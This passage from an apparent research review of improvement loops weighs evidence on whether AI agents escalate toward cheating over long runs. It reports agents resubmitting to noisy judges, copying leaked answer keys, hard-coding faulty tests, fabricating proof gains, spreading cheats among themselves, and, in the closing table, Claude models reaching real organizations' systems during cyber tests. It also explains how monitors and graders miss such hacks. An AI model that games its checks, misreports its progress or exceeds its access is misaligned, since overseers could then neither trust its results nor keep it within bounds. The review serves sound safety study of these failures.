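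Without the refusal check, the loop would have accepted the higher-scoring versions, and the models would have lost much of their helpfulness. In their last 80 hours on the 72-billion-parameter model, with the check in place, the agents made 112 more submissions without any improvement. These totals support the argument about constraints, but they don't establish strong escalation because they don't show whether the agents proposed overly cautious models more often as the week went on.

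A looser check in the 48-hour runs missed some damage. It tested whether each model could still follow precise instructions, but it used only 200 prompts, so it couldn't reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The best method lowered this score for all ten kinds of bad behavior, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one drop could be noise, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be chance. The cheating monitor would not count these drops, because the agents had broken no rule. When a constraint allows some loss, a loop may use most of that allowance, so reviewers should check how much the score fell as well as whether the change passed.

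### Bad conduct from the start

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, tried to monitor its agents' behavior during runs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours. During a run, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. Another model rated how well the agent's goal and behavior matched what the researchers wanted. An agent could lie when questioned, but many answers were surprisingly frank.

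The worst run went wrong almost immediately. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and language models judged the result. The agents soon discovered that a judge could give the same text 3.0 one time and 5.75 another. They kept resubmitting it to get a high score, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

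The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed how the score was calculated, and gave them a human researcher's draft to build on. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. They seemed to prioritize their original instruction to maximize the score over the later requests.

Arcadia Impact then repeated the project with a different model and no interventions, for 16 hours instead of six. The agents behaved in much the same way. This is weak evidence against the idea that behavior deteriorates over time, because a run that starts this badly has little room to get worse. The assignment may also have encouraged cheating, since it called for evidence on only one side and the agents may have taken that as a sign that misrepresenting results was acceptable.

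The judges were so noisy that submitting the same text ten times and keeping the highest score would gain more than most honest edits would. Resubmitting would have gained nothing if the leaderboard had averaged the scores for identical texts instead of using the highest.

### What changed during the runs

In another Arcadia project, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimizing directly against the hidden evaluation. A third submitted at least ten near-identical solutions in a row. It explained that its leading solutions differed by less than the noise in the score, and that only its best result would count. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

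The third agent's behavior is the closest of these cases to premise 4, which predicts that agents turn to harmful options when honest ones stop working. It gambled on noise once real differences had become too small to measure. But this is only one agent, and it was ahead rather than failing repeatedly. Its near-duplicates wasted effort but did not necessarily make the solution worse.

In the most successful project, the agents were trying to give a model hidden behaviors that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, then designed harder tests for themselves and used them to find a method that worked. The agents behaved in roughly the same way in a second run. Running out of measurable progress therefore doesn't always lead to cheating, since agents already at the maximum score have nothing to gain from it. The danger seems greater when genuine gains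 have run out but the score can still rise, as it could with the noisy judges.

One agent on the blog post project improved after a restart. With an empty conversation history, it stopped resubmitting other agents' texts and collected data from a research forum. When it then lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately returned to chasing the score. The restart may have helped for the same reason that clearing an agent's history helped in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Competition is a more obvious explanation for the relapse than session length.

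In all of Arcadia's runs, the agents' descriptions of their own work became harder and harder to understand. One late title included the phrase "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". Each run also produced a couple of hundred submissions. Even if the agents' behavior stays the same, harmful changes may be harder to spot late in a run because reviewers can no longer easily tell what the agents are doing.

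### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting

The strongest evidence against escalation comes from AIDE², a system by Srikanth and colleagues in which one agent rewrites another's code. Over eight days in 2026, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Five of those came in the first half of the run, so improvements became rarer, as in other loops.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on code for graphics processors, using a variant of the kernel study by Zhao and colleagues. They counted a hack if the code ran more than 2% faster on its own but lost over half of that speedup, or crashed, when it was part of a training program. The test covered 38 pairs of an operation and a training program:

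| Agent | Hacked pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Version accepted at step 85 | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Agent designed by people | 15 of 38 | 39% |

The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the decline came from the code and instructions around it, or from chance. The sample is small, and if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall from 55% to 32% would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. The last step, from 39% to 32%, is a difference of only three pairs. The later agents may also have found fewer speedups of any kind, which would lower the rate.

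The comparison is also between successive agents, not between early and late steps of one agent's work. The result shows that a loop can rewrite an agent for days without making it more prone to reward hacking. But each agent had only 20 steps for each piece of code, so how any of them would behave at step 500 of its own run remains unknown.

### Why AIDE² may have become more honest

The loop judges each rewrite by a hidden grade:

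1. The rewritten agent works on a set of research tasks and sees a public score for each attempt.
2. It chooses one final solution for each task.
3. The system scores these solutions on private data that the agent never sees, and averages the results.
4. The loop keeps the rewrite only if this average beats the best so far.

An agent gains nothing under this rule by getting better at gaming the public score. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score would have accepted them. Some were probably just unlucky, since several rejected rewrites fell short by less than the noise, but others may have been better only at raising the public score.

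Every prompt that asked the final agent to write code also included a new reminder that private data would decide its score and that it should prefer robust, general solutions. A similar reminder stopped agents from memorizing answers in the project on Quran recordings, so this one may explain part of the decline here. A simple way to find out would be to repeat the test on the original agent with only this reminder added.

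The agent gained another safeguard, a rule against choosing solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed its decisions, they found that the rule had never changed which solution it picked. A safeguard's presence in the code is therefore weak evidence that it works.

AIDE² also repaired a faulty evaluator. The private scoring program for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and a rewrite added a small patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault rather than exploiting it. That is encouraging, but the repair probably also raised the agent's grade, because one failure no longer ruined the whole result. The episode therefore doesn't show what the system would do if acting honestly lowered its score. It does show that a rewrite could affect how the private evaluation ran. A different patch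 could have used the same access to inflate the grade, which is a good reason to keep the scoring program beyond the agent's reach.

### A test that no honest agent can pass

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a project that used agents to review commercial contracts, in which a faulty test case accidentally exposed cheating. The answer key for that case, one of 47, required the agent to report an ordinary period in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases.

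The agents had found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. When the developers removed those files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1%, or 32 of 47. The same thing had happened with other test sets, where the real pass rates behind perfect scores were as low as 35.3%.

The developers then started planting cases on purpose that an agent can't pass legitimately. If an agent passes one, they investigate before accepting any change. They don't need to know how an agent might obtain the answers, so the method can reveal a leak that nobody has thought of.

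Planted cases need answers that an honest agent is unlikely to give by chance. With yes-or-no questions, one wrong answer in the key is not enough to show copying. If the key contains ten wrong answers, an honest agent that is right 90% of the time will match about one, while an agent that copies the whole key will match all ten.

Unpassable cases should also be kept out of the feedback that guides the loop. In the same project, a data error marked a contract as acceptable though it lacked required tax clauses. The loop treated the agent's correct objection as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from its instructions. An agent that tries to fix its failure on an unpassable case could do similar damage.

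The method can miss problems. An agent that recognizes a planted case could fail it deliberately, although the developers have not seen this happen. An agent that copies only a few answers may not copy any of the planted ones. The cases also can't detect repeated submissions, lucky seeds or a model that refuses too much, because none of these requires the answer key.

The contract project's runs lasted only about five iterations, so they provide no evidence of how agents behave over several days. But planted cases could help researchers tell when cheating begins in longer runs. If every evaluation included a few, the log would show when an agent first passed one, and researchers could check whether that happened before or after its genuine improvements ran out.

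## Self-play, training and memory: loops that change the agent

AIDE² rewrote its agent's code for eight days, but the agent's language model stayed the same. Other loops retrain the model or change what it reads before its next attempt. If premise 5 is right and accepted harm makes later harm more likely, these loops should show this effect most clearly, because bad behavior can outlast the change that introduced it.

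Harm can carry over in three ways. Training can build it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. An agent can also pass it on through its own history or notes, or through a record that other agents read. The evidence is strongest for shared records, where a single accepted cheat can lead most other agents to cheat. Training can also reinforce bad behavior, though checks on the rewarded work seem to help. Notes passed on little harm in the one experiment that tested them directly.

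### Hide-and-seek

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Each time one side finds a winning strategy, the other faces a new problem, so nobody has to design harder tasks. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go this way.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, applied the method at OpenAI to hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Nothing rewarded either team for using the objects, but new strategies appeared in this order:

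| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

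In surfing, seekers exploited a simulator quirk that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and move the box while standing on it. The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge.

The exploit appeared only after the hiders had taken away the seekers' ordinary tool and some 270 million games had passed without a new strategy. It looks as if the seekers turned to an exploit because they had run out of ordinary strategies. But they also had to be good with ramps and boxes before they could surf, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to stumble on a quirk. Baker and colleagues mention other exploits, such as hiders leaving the arena behind a shield of boxes, but don't say when they appeared, so the only evidence is one late exploit.

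The hiders also closed the loophole, but imperfectly, because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. In self-play, the opponent is rewarded for countering an exploit that hurts it, but a loop that optimizes against a fixed benchmark has no opponent to do this.

### Labels that get worse each round

Language models can invent their own tasks as well as their own opponents. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves coding tasks, and the system runs the code to check the results. No program can check the answers to most questions, so other systems let the model supply the answers too.

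Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes math questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round works as follows:

1. The Solver answers each of the Challenger's questions ten times. Training rewards the Challenger by 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one. An even split earns the full reward, and complete agreement earns nothing.
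2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver's most common answer to each becomes its label, meaning the answer that the system treats as correct.
3. The system keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. Training rewards the Solver for giving the label as its answer.

To see how many labels were right, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The last two columns show how often a Solver answered the same questions correctly:

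| Round | Correct labels | Solver from round 1 | Solver from that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% | 50.5% |

The share of wrong labels therefore rose from 21% to 37%. The questions had become harder, since the unchanged round-1 Solver scored 12 points lower over the same period. This added difficulty may explain most of the 16-point drop in label accuracy. GPT-4o probably also made more mistakes on the harder questions. As with the repaired programs, more bad examples got through without any sign that the Solver had become worse.

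Training on these labels still helped at first. The largest model in this test, with 4 billion parameters, scored 42.6 on math benchmarks before training, 49.1 after three rounds and 46.5 after the fourth. The smallest peaked after one round. All three models finished well above their starting scores, so the later rounds undid only part of the gain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, stayed roughly level and began to decline at round 9. To measure how much new material each round contained, they fitted a small model to the previous round's questions and answers and checked whether the new ones were harder to predict. From round 3 onward, the new ones were mostly no harder to predict. They conclude that the model was repeatedly learning from what it could already produce, and they propose stopping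 when two rounds in a row add little new material. Their explanation is plausible, but wrong labels were probably accumulating too, and the run doesn't show how much of the decline each caused.

Not every system declines so soon. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions they write themselves, reports little or no improvement after the second round. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that interpret images, reports that accuracy was still rising in the fifth round. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the labels became more accurate over three rounds. That system labeled existing questions instead of inventing new ones, so no Challenger was steering it toward questions on which its answers disagreed.

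### Wrong answers without cheating

A falling share of correct labels is not evidence that a model has started to cheat. R-Zero's Solver gives the answers it rates most likely, and the most common one, which becomes the label, is sometimes wrong. Suppose five of ten answers to a question are 12 and three are 14, which is correct. The label is 12, so training makes 12 more likely and 14 less likely, and in the next round perhaps seven of ten answers are 12. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities are much more common on difficult questions.

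This counts as reward hacking under the broad definition, because agreement rises but accuracy does not. But a monitor looking for cheating would not detect it. The remedy is to check the labels externally, for example by running code.

The Challenger is closer to exploiting its reward, which it can earn by writing unclear questions, because these can split the Solver's answers just as well as hard ones. The system drops questions on which fewer than three answers agree, which removes the worst cases but not questions with two reasonable readings.

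*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that wrong labels don't always compound, because each training step combines many questions and mistakes peculiar to one question largely cancel out. A misconception that affects many questions, however, pulls the model in one direction. In the paper's experiments, when the model's most common answer to a question outside the training set was wrong, it switched to a correct one about three times as often as chance would predict. The paper predicts problems when questions share errors, or when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate.

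In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) test premise 5 more cleanly by running the same loop with and without a known source of bad labels. A small model learned to add long numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding each block and joining the results. For 1133 + 2244, it adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, then joins 33 and 77 into the correct answer, 3377. The method fails when one block must carry into the next. For 1160 + 2245, it joins 33 and 105 into 33105, but the answer is 3405. The model trained on these joined results as labels, then used its own predictions to label longer sums.

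Without a filter, accuracy improved at first and later deteriorated. When the researchers filtered out every sum with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving and could still solve such sums in the final tests. Accepted errors therefore caused later errors in this loop. The errors were mechanical, though, so they are not evidence of whether a model that has cheated becomes more willing to cheat.

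In another of their tasks, finding routes through connected rooms, results depended heavily on the starting model. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms after 12 rounds. A model that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. If mistakes in different rooms were independent, the first model would initially label about 92% of 13-room routes correctly and the second only 5%.

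### Rewarding workarounds in training

Reinforcement learning can train deliberate shortcuts into a model's weights, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), a report on two large models of that name, describes this risk in coding tasks. In early experiments, the model sometimes looked up the published repair when it was supposed to repair an old version of a real program. When asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, for example, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code.

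Training compares 16 attempts at each task and, before some further adjustments, encourages or discourages each one by

reward − average reward of the group.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and one of those four copied a published repair. The average reward is 0.25, so the copied repair gets +0.75, and training reinforces it as much as each of the three honest ones. If a grader notices the copying and sets that attempt's reward to zero, the average falls to 0.19. The copied repair then gets −0.19 and each honest one gets +0.81.

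Xiaomi used this correction along with several other defenses. It trained the model on examples in which faulty reasoning leads toward a shortcut and the model then corrects itself. It removed later versions of the code from the test environments and blocked network access to published solutions. A separate agent searched the environments for remaining exploits, and the team closed them until the agent could find no more. This counts somewhat against premise 2, since the exploits that one agent could find did run out. Audits continued during the main run in case the search had missed any shortcuts.

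Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts for both models throughout the run, while the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Long training that rewards test results therefore doesn't always produce a visible rise in cheating.

The 2% includes only detected hacks. The grader cancelled a reward only when it found evidence that the attempt relied on an outside or leaked answer, so a subtler trick could earn full reward and become more common unnoticed. Even 2% is a lot when each training step includes about 25,000 attempts. If the figure covers all of them, a single step could have included up to 500 confirmed hacks.

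In a smaller comparison, models that Xiaomi trained without the grader that compares attempts increasingly adopted workarounds that might help pass the tests, such as hiding error messages, loosening checks on input and changing settings just for the evaluation. Models trained with the grader tended to make smaller repairs that stayed within the task, which suggests that the defenses prevented such workarounds.

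This is some of the best evidence for strong escalation, since the model's own proposals changed for the worse as training went on. It also fits premise 5, because each rewarded workaround makes the next one more likely. But Xiaomi doesn't say how many of these workarounds there were. And besides canceling rewards for copying, the grader favored well-made repairs over clumsy ones, which may have mattered more.

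### Loops that grade themselves

An agent can also mislead itself without any change to its weights. In July 2026, Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to get more signups from simulated visitors. The simulator responded to properties of the site such as its size and the number of signup steps, and the agent could not reach it. Three loops used the same agent and differed in who decided whether to keep a change and in what feedback the agent then received. Each ran three times for six cycles, starting from about 33 signups:

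| Who decided | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Best average signups | Final average signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the changes | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, though 56% of its changes had no benefit or did harm. When the loop relied on the agent's own assessments to decide which changes to keep, it accepted all of them and lost much of its early progress.

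One of these runs looks like a clear case of weak escalation. The first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104, and the next three, which included a testimonial and an extra form field, lowered them to 91. The agent started with obvious improvements, such as removing signup steps, then followed standard marketing advice that happened not to work on these visitors.

The early changes weren't all harmless either. The third removed a verification step, which the simulator counted as a gain of nine signups, but a real company might have wanted the protection against fake accounts. In another run, the stronger model rejected the same kind of change for that reason, and the experiment scored its decision as an error.

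The stronger model accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and rejected 38% of the real improvements. It once approved a redesigned headline section that reduced signups by 23. But it made neither kind of mistake on a second task, where the requirements were visible in the files. Park and Choi conclude that giving a judge access to the actual outcome matters more than improving its judgment.

The experiment is also a small test of premise 5. The self-grading loop kept its harmful changes, while the simulator's loop discarded them. If accepted harm led to more harm, the self-grading agent should have made worse proposals. The share of proposals that brought no gain was 56% in all three loops, but with only 18 proposals per loop, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The simulator's loop also ended with a better website, which was harder to improve.

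A real deployment that prompted the study had stagnated for longer. Over six weeks, a loop running a web service accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The loop's own log would have shown success throughout. The loop rewarded new analysis, so even an analysis of why nothing was improving counted as progress. After its operators added a separate check on real outcomes, the agent went back to releasing changes. This was a single case without a control group, and wasted work is less serious than harm.

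### One accepted cheat

Agents that share a record can influence each other much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent submissions. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the expected answer for that one input.

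In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Each submission was marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that difference could come from the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may tempt the next. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the records, so that agents with the same problems saw different numbers of them:

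| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Here the accepted cheat must have caused the increase, which happened without any change to the models' weights. This is strong evidence for premise 5.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. This difference may not hold for other tasks or versions, because Vaid cites an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

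Most of the experiments planted the first violation, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how it begins. The exception is the teams' first round, in which 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Simply describing an acceptance rule can apparently weaken an explicit ban on cheating.

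An accepted cheat could encourage other agents to cheat by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. The recorded acceptance clearly mattered, because the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Most agents still copied it, so the example itself probably mattered too.

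In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated. Teams cheated at about the same rate in the first round, when the record was empty, so it is unclear how much seeing a rejected cheat increased cheating. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

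Many improvement loops keep a similar record, a log of earlier attempts marked as kept or discarded. Even in a loop with a single agent, the agent could copy accepted cheats from this log. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate.

### What the next task inherits

Roth and colleagues could not tell whether one hack at Wordle led to the next or some runs were prone to cheating from the start. Vaid removed that ambiguity by controlling what agents saw on a first problem, then giving them a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Among agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. The effect thus carried over to the second problem, but many of the agents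 who saw the cheat had presumably cheated on the first problem themselves, so it may come from their own conduct as much as from the teammate's.

Notes had much less effect. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the two rates were 39% and 32%. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to about 17 percentage points. Starting a fresh session may therefore remove much of the inherited risk, which fits the improvement that Cai and colleagues saw after clearing agents' histories. But it isn't a reliable safeguard, because later versions of the agent in Roesner and Kohno's experiment inherited a harmful standing instruction. Notes that give orders therefore need review, though those that describe past work may be fairly safe.

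### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each to see how far a cheat would spread. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct programs, which failed the faulty test. The other 191 were free to choose. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels.

On the first of two problems, the share of free agents who cheated rose in every round, from 11% to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one neighbor that cheated and 2% among the rest. This is strong escalation in the terms of the escalation argument, because harmful proposals became more common while the models, the task and the rules stayed the same.

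The planted cheat can't have caused all the cheating. At first only its six neighbors, about 3% of the free agents, could see it, yet 11% cheated in the first round. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when the record showed six honest teammates whose programs had failed, and none cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest work fail was enough to make some agents cheat, which may explain the rest of the first-round cheating. This supports premise 4, though the failures were other agents', not their own.

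On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat. A cheat that spreads quickly on one task may therefore not spread at all on another, and two problems are too few to tell which result is more typical. Every task in the study was a programming exercise with one faulty test, so the percentages don't apply to incidents in which agents have broken rules outside the laboratory.

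Warnings worked well if they came early. In the networks where honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30%. In small teams, a warning in the group chat left 20% of agents cheating if the cheat had no label, but 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before marking any work as accepted. If a loop accepts changes overnight and people review them in the morning, agents may spend hours building on an accepted cheat before anyone checks it.

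## Rule-breaking when permitted options fail

Premise 4 of the escalation argument is that agents turn to harmful options more often after failures. Many agents cheat when no honest option can succeed, but some cheat while honest options remain, and others stop and report the problem. Hardly any experiments have followed a single agent through a series of failures to see whether it becomes more willing to cheat.

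### Impossible tasks

A task that nobody can complete honestly is the extreme case of exhaustion. The chance of a genuine gain is zero from the start, so the agent can only cheat, give up or keep failing.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering the tests of ordinary programming problems. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task description. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

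On SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 cheated on about half of the conflicting tasks. On self-contained contest problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. With looser instructions, which didn't tell the agent to look for faulty tests, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92% of the conflicting contest problems. With the strict instructions, it cheated in 1%. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The tasks were impossible under both sets of instructions, so a lack of honest options can't by itself explain the high rates.

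Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, tested 44 model versions on 20 simple tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the description. Each version attempted every task three times. The agents cheated in 64% of attempts, nearly always by writing a special case for the faulty test:

| Model family | Versions before July 2026 | Versions from July 2026 | Latest version tested |
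|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT | 94% | 51% | 0% |
| Gemini | 86% | 67% | 13% |
| Qwen | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 52% | 43% |
| Kimi | 85% | 93% | 90% |

The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the amount of pressure together explained 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly always did. A generalization about what agents do when they have run out of permitted options would therefore be wrong for many of them.

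Ninety-nine percent of the cheating programs passed the four honest tests, so incompetence didn't cause the cheating. The instruction that a task was accepted only when all tests passed may have contributed. A similar sentence greatly increased cheating in Vaid's experiments.

The results of these experiments may exaggerate how often agents would cheat in a loop that tolerates a cycle without progress. The tasks were impossible, so an honest agent had to hand in work that failed a test. When a loop runs out of improvements, the agent can leave the program alone and nothing gets worse.

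### Does failure itself lead to cheating?

Testing premise 4 requires comparing the same agent with and without earlier failures. Ozer and colleagues did this in a limited way by varying what they told the agents. With no added pressure, agents cheated in 64.7% of attempts. The rate was 67.2% when the instructions said that three earlier attempts had failed and that another failure would be escalated, and 61.4% when they said that agents that failed would be shut down. These differences are small, and the one for repeated failure could easily be chance. But the agents had only read about their failures and had not spent hours trying things that didn't work.

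Zhong and colleagues came closer by giving agents real failures. Across all models, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 33% with a single submission and 38% when agents could submit again after failing. They suggest that failure may have made the agents more inclined to cheat. But more submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat. If every submission carried an independent 33% risk, agents would cheat in 98% of runs with ten submissions. The actual increase was far smaller, so it seems that most agents that would cheat did so by their first submission, and most of the others did not cheat later. Agents could also run the tests before submitting, so some had probably seen several failures before their first submission.

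Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy problems than on impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones took longer to understand. Roth and colleagues found the opposite in puzzle games, so difficulty is a poor measure of whether an agent has run out of permitted options.

Two other benchmarks put agents under pressure more systematically. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents access to harmful tools and varies conditions such as time limits, resource scarcity and mission urgency. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives an agent an ordinary performance target in a simulated computer system and compares paired versions of each scenario. Both designs can show whether pressure makes violations more common, but they compare scenarios, so a higher rate under pressure would not show that an agent's behavior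 gets worse as a run goes on.

The most direct evidence of a change within a run comes from a model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic identified patterns of activity in Claude that correspond to desperation. When they strengthened these patterns, Claude became more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve. The Decoder reports that in one example, Claude had to add up a list of numbers in an unrealistically short time, and the desperation patterns grew steadily stronger as its attempts failed.

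Together, these findings suggest how premise 4 could work, with failure strengthening a pattern and the pattern making cheating more likely. The evidence for the second step is stronger, because the researchers manipulated the pattern directly. The first step is less certain, because a rising signal in one example could reflect a conversation that contained more and more bad news.

### Fabricated gains in a proof library

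*OPAL* (2026) tested something much closer to an improvement loop. Its agents tried to reduce the computation needed to check computer-checked mathematical proofs, under rules meant to keep the proofs valid. One rule compared the assumptions behind key theorems before and after each change. Agents broke it three times, all in the hardest project. In one case, the agent replaced a proof with a placeholder that the checker accepts without proof, so the check took almost no computation but the theorem was left unproven.

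The paper therefore suggests that agents game the score when honest gains are hard to find. But this is based on only three cases, and most of the failures involved no gaming. The agent had usually broken something and believed it had succeeded.

A second experiment varied how strictly the system enforced the rules, with 30 attempts in each set-up. A result counted as fabricated if the loop accepted it but the full rules would have rejected it:

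| Rules | Accepted | Fabricated | Genuine | Median cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced | 26 | 0 (0%) | 26 | 20.3% |
| Advice only | 27 | 2 (7%) | 25 | 12.5% |
| None | 27 | 13 (48%) | 14 | 32.6% |

Someone who looked only at the score would have preferred the agents without rules, although nearly half of their accepted results were fabricated. This is more good evidence for premise 3, that an acceptance rule based on the score can't separate real gains from harmful ones.

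It is also evidence that agents sometimes cheat when they don't have to. With the rules enforced, agents found genuine improvements in 26 of the 30 attempts. If all three set-ups used the same 30 problems, at least nine of the 13 fabricated results were for problems that an agent could have improved honestly. The agents had apparently taken the easier route, and advice alone usually prevented this.

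### Security flaws over rounds of revision

Harmful changes can also become more common without any cheating. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had language models revise programs over ten rounds and checked for security flaws after each one. Flaws were more frequent in later rounds. Even when the researchers asked for better security, the models fixed obvious flaws but introduced subtler ones. Each new version also tended to look more sophisticated, which could persuade a developer to trust it.

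This increase occurred within a series of revisions, so it fits strong escalation better than most of the evidence from impossible tasks does. But a shortage of permitted options doesn't seem to be the reason. More complex programs had more flaws, and the programs became more complex with each round. Later versions may also contain flaws from earlier rounds, so the number of flaws in each version can rise faster than the number of new mistakes.

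*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) examined 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o. Even when the prompts emphasized security, 28.6% of the results became less secure. The paper attributes this to the model giving up security for speed, features and readability, for example by removing code that checks a program's input. Deleting a slow safety check from Liquid is the same kind of change, and a model can make it in the first round as well as in later ones. Because prompting was not enough, the paper recommends firmer outside constraints.

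### Incidents outside the test environment

The most serious cases of rule-breaking in 2026 took place during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organizations. Each model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a piece of secret text. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic published enough detail to show what each model had tried first:

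| Model | What happened first | When it turned to outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target | Action 1,816 of about 2,070 |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically, which it noticed at action 486 | Broke into other systems from action 772 of about 1,330 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target by accident and could not abort the task | After trying other permitted routes |
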